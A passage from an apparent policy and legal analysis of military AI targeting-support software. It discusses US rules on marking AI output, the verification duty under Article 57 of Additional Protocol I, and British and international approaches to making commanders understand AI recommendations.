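Congress may legislate instead. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but that approval doesn't make them law. A rule about who holds authority would also not stop officers from approving recommendations without checking them.

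### Analysis: a warning that has probably lapsed

The Biden administration came closest to a marking rule. In October 2024 it issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a framework for governing AI in national security. The framework required agencies to warn readers when a report or intelligence analysis was based solely on AI output. It also restricted one kind of prediction, barring agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people.

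The word "solely" made the warning rule narrow. An analyst who added a sentence to a model-written report could argue that the rule no longer applied. The rule also would not have applied to the school at Minab, because people had made that classification. And the label "produced by AI" shows a report's origin, but not which sentences are information and which are judgements.

Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senators asked for an investigation into an aborted operation to intercept a target. According to press reports they cited, US special forces in the Pacific had circulated intelligence containing a falsehood that AI may have generated. Nobody has independently confirmed this. If it happened, the rule might still have helped, because a warning on the report could have led somebody to check the claim before the operation began.

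The framework is probably no longer in force. NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but NSM-25 had ordered the framework's creation and the White House published the two together, so "associated guidance" most naturally includes it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting the rights it mentions.

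NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, due on the same day as the weapons directive. No public version seems to exist, and some of the new rules may be in a classified annex. Until a replacement appears, the rule still in force for analysts is ICD 203, which requires them to separate information from judgement but was written for human authors.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This applies to advisory software as well as weapons. People have to monitor recommendations before anyone acts on them. The memorandum also aims to stop companies from blocking or disabling AI systems on which US forces depend, so a supplier's own limits on what its model may do are an unreliable substitute for a government rule.

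### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to an attack whatever software the attacker uses. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. This duty is also a legal reason to give the gunners a stop control. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is in military use, they must presume that it is not.

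The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol. But the ICRC's study of customary law treats the duty to verify as binding on every state, and the US military's manual requires feasible precautions to protect civilians. Since 2023 the manual has also directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

When it ratified the protocol, Britain said it understood "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. At the bridge, a patrol can see the vehicle. If the patrol can answer before 14:12 and the commander doesn't ask, it is hard to argue that she did everything feasible. If the vehicle is already firing at her troops, she may have to rely on the camera. A building on a target list is an easier case, because it won't move while someone takes a new picture.

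The person who approves a strike needs some reason to believe the software's output other than the output itself. An independent source would do, and a record of how often the software was right in similar conditions might too. The article doesn't require her to understand how the software works. Commanders have always relied on intelligence they could not personally check, such as a report from an informant they will never meet. But an approver who can't see the basis for an output, has no other source and doesn't know the error rate has verified almost nothing. Unless further checking is impracticable, she should ask for more evidence or refuse approval.

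In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. US intelligence officers had meant to attack a Yugoslav arms agency but located it at the wrong address. The databases used to check for such mistakes did not have the embassy's current site. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal decided that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had supplied the wrong information.

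The decision seems fair to the aircrew. It also shows that the threat of prosecution is a weak protection against bad data, because each person in the chain may have relied reasonably on the one before. The same could happen when a program takes the place of one of those people. The same committee held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. For AI outputs, this is the more useful duty, because it falls on the people who can change the database and the screen.

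An officer with 17 seconds for each item can't feasibly do much, but her superiors decided how many items she would receive. The treaty's text doesn't settle how far a force may rely on a shortage of time that it created itself. For targets chosen weeks in advance, though, the planners had time, and Article 57 applies to them as well as to the person who gave the final approval.

Article 57 doesn't mention labels, but labelling each output by kind would help a commander comply with it. If she mistakes a forecast for a sighting, she may believe she has verified something when she has not.

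### The Red Cross, the declaration, the UN talks and Britain

| Document | Legal force | Covers software that only advises? | Must the kind of output be marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross recommendations | Advice to states | Yes | No fixed labels, but users should be able to question an output and check it |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Political commitment | Yes | No; it asks for training and human care |
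| UN draft text on autonomous weapons | Still under negotiation | No | No; it asks for human judgement and control |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Mandatory within Britain's Ministry of Defence | Yes | No, but the people concerned must understand the outputs |

The ICRC treats autonomous weapons and decision-support software separately. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It wants decision-support software to assist the judgements that the law requires of people, without replacing those judgements. A human signature alone doesn't meet that standard, because an officer can't judge an output she has no way to question.

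The United States initiated the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Its most relevant commitment is to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Such training is useful, but nobody enforces the declaration, and a state could keep this commitment even if its screens displayed observations, predictions and recommendations in the same way.

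The UN talks are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft that the chair circulated in May 2025 covered autonomous weapons, which it defined much as the American directive does. Its central requirement was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Negotiators may have changed the wording since, and they were due to report to a review conference in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a text that others accept. Even a strong treaty on these lines would not cover a system like Lavender if an officer approved each strike. In December 2024 the General Assembly opened a wider discussion of military AI that could include such systems, but it began by asking states for their views rather than drafting rules.

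Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is the strictest of the four for decision support. It covers AI across the ministry and requires parts of the organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI use. It also implements an earlier British principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the means of understanding must be built into the design. A design with a single "accept" button and a caption whose source nobody can open would be unlikely to satisfy that principle.

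The principle's effect depends on what the ministry accepts as proof. A training certificate shows only that an operator attended a course. If a unit ran the comprehension test on its own display and one in five operators couldn't say whether anyone had ordered the strike, the responsible officer would have measured evidence for sending the system back to its developers.
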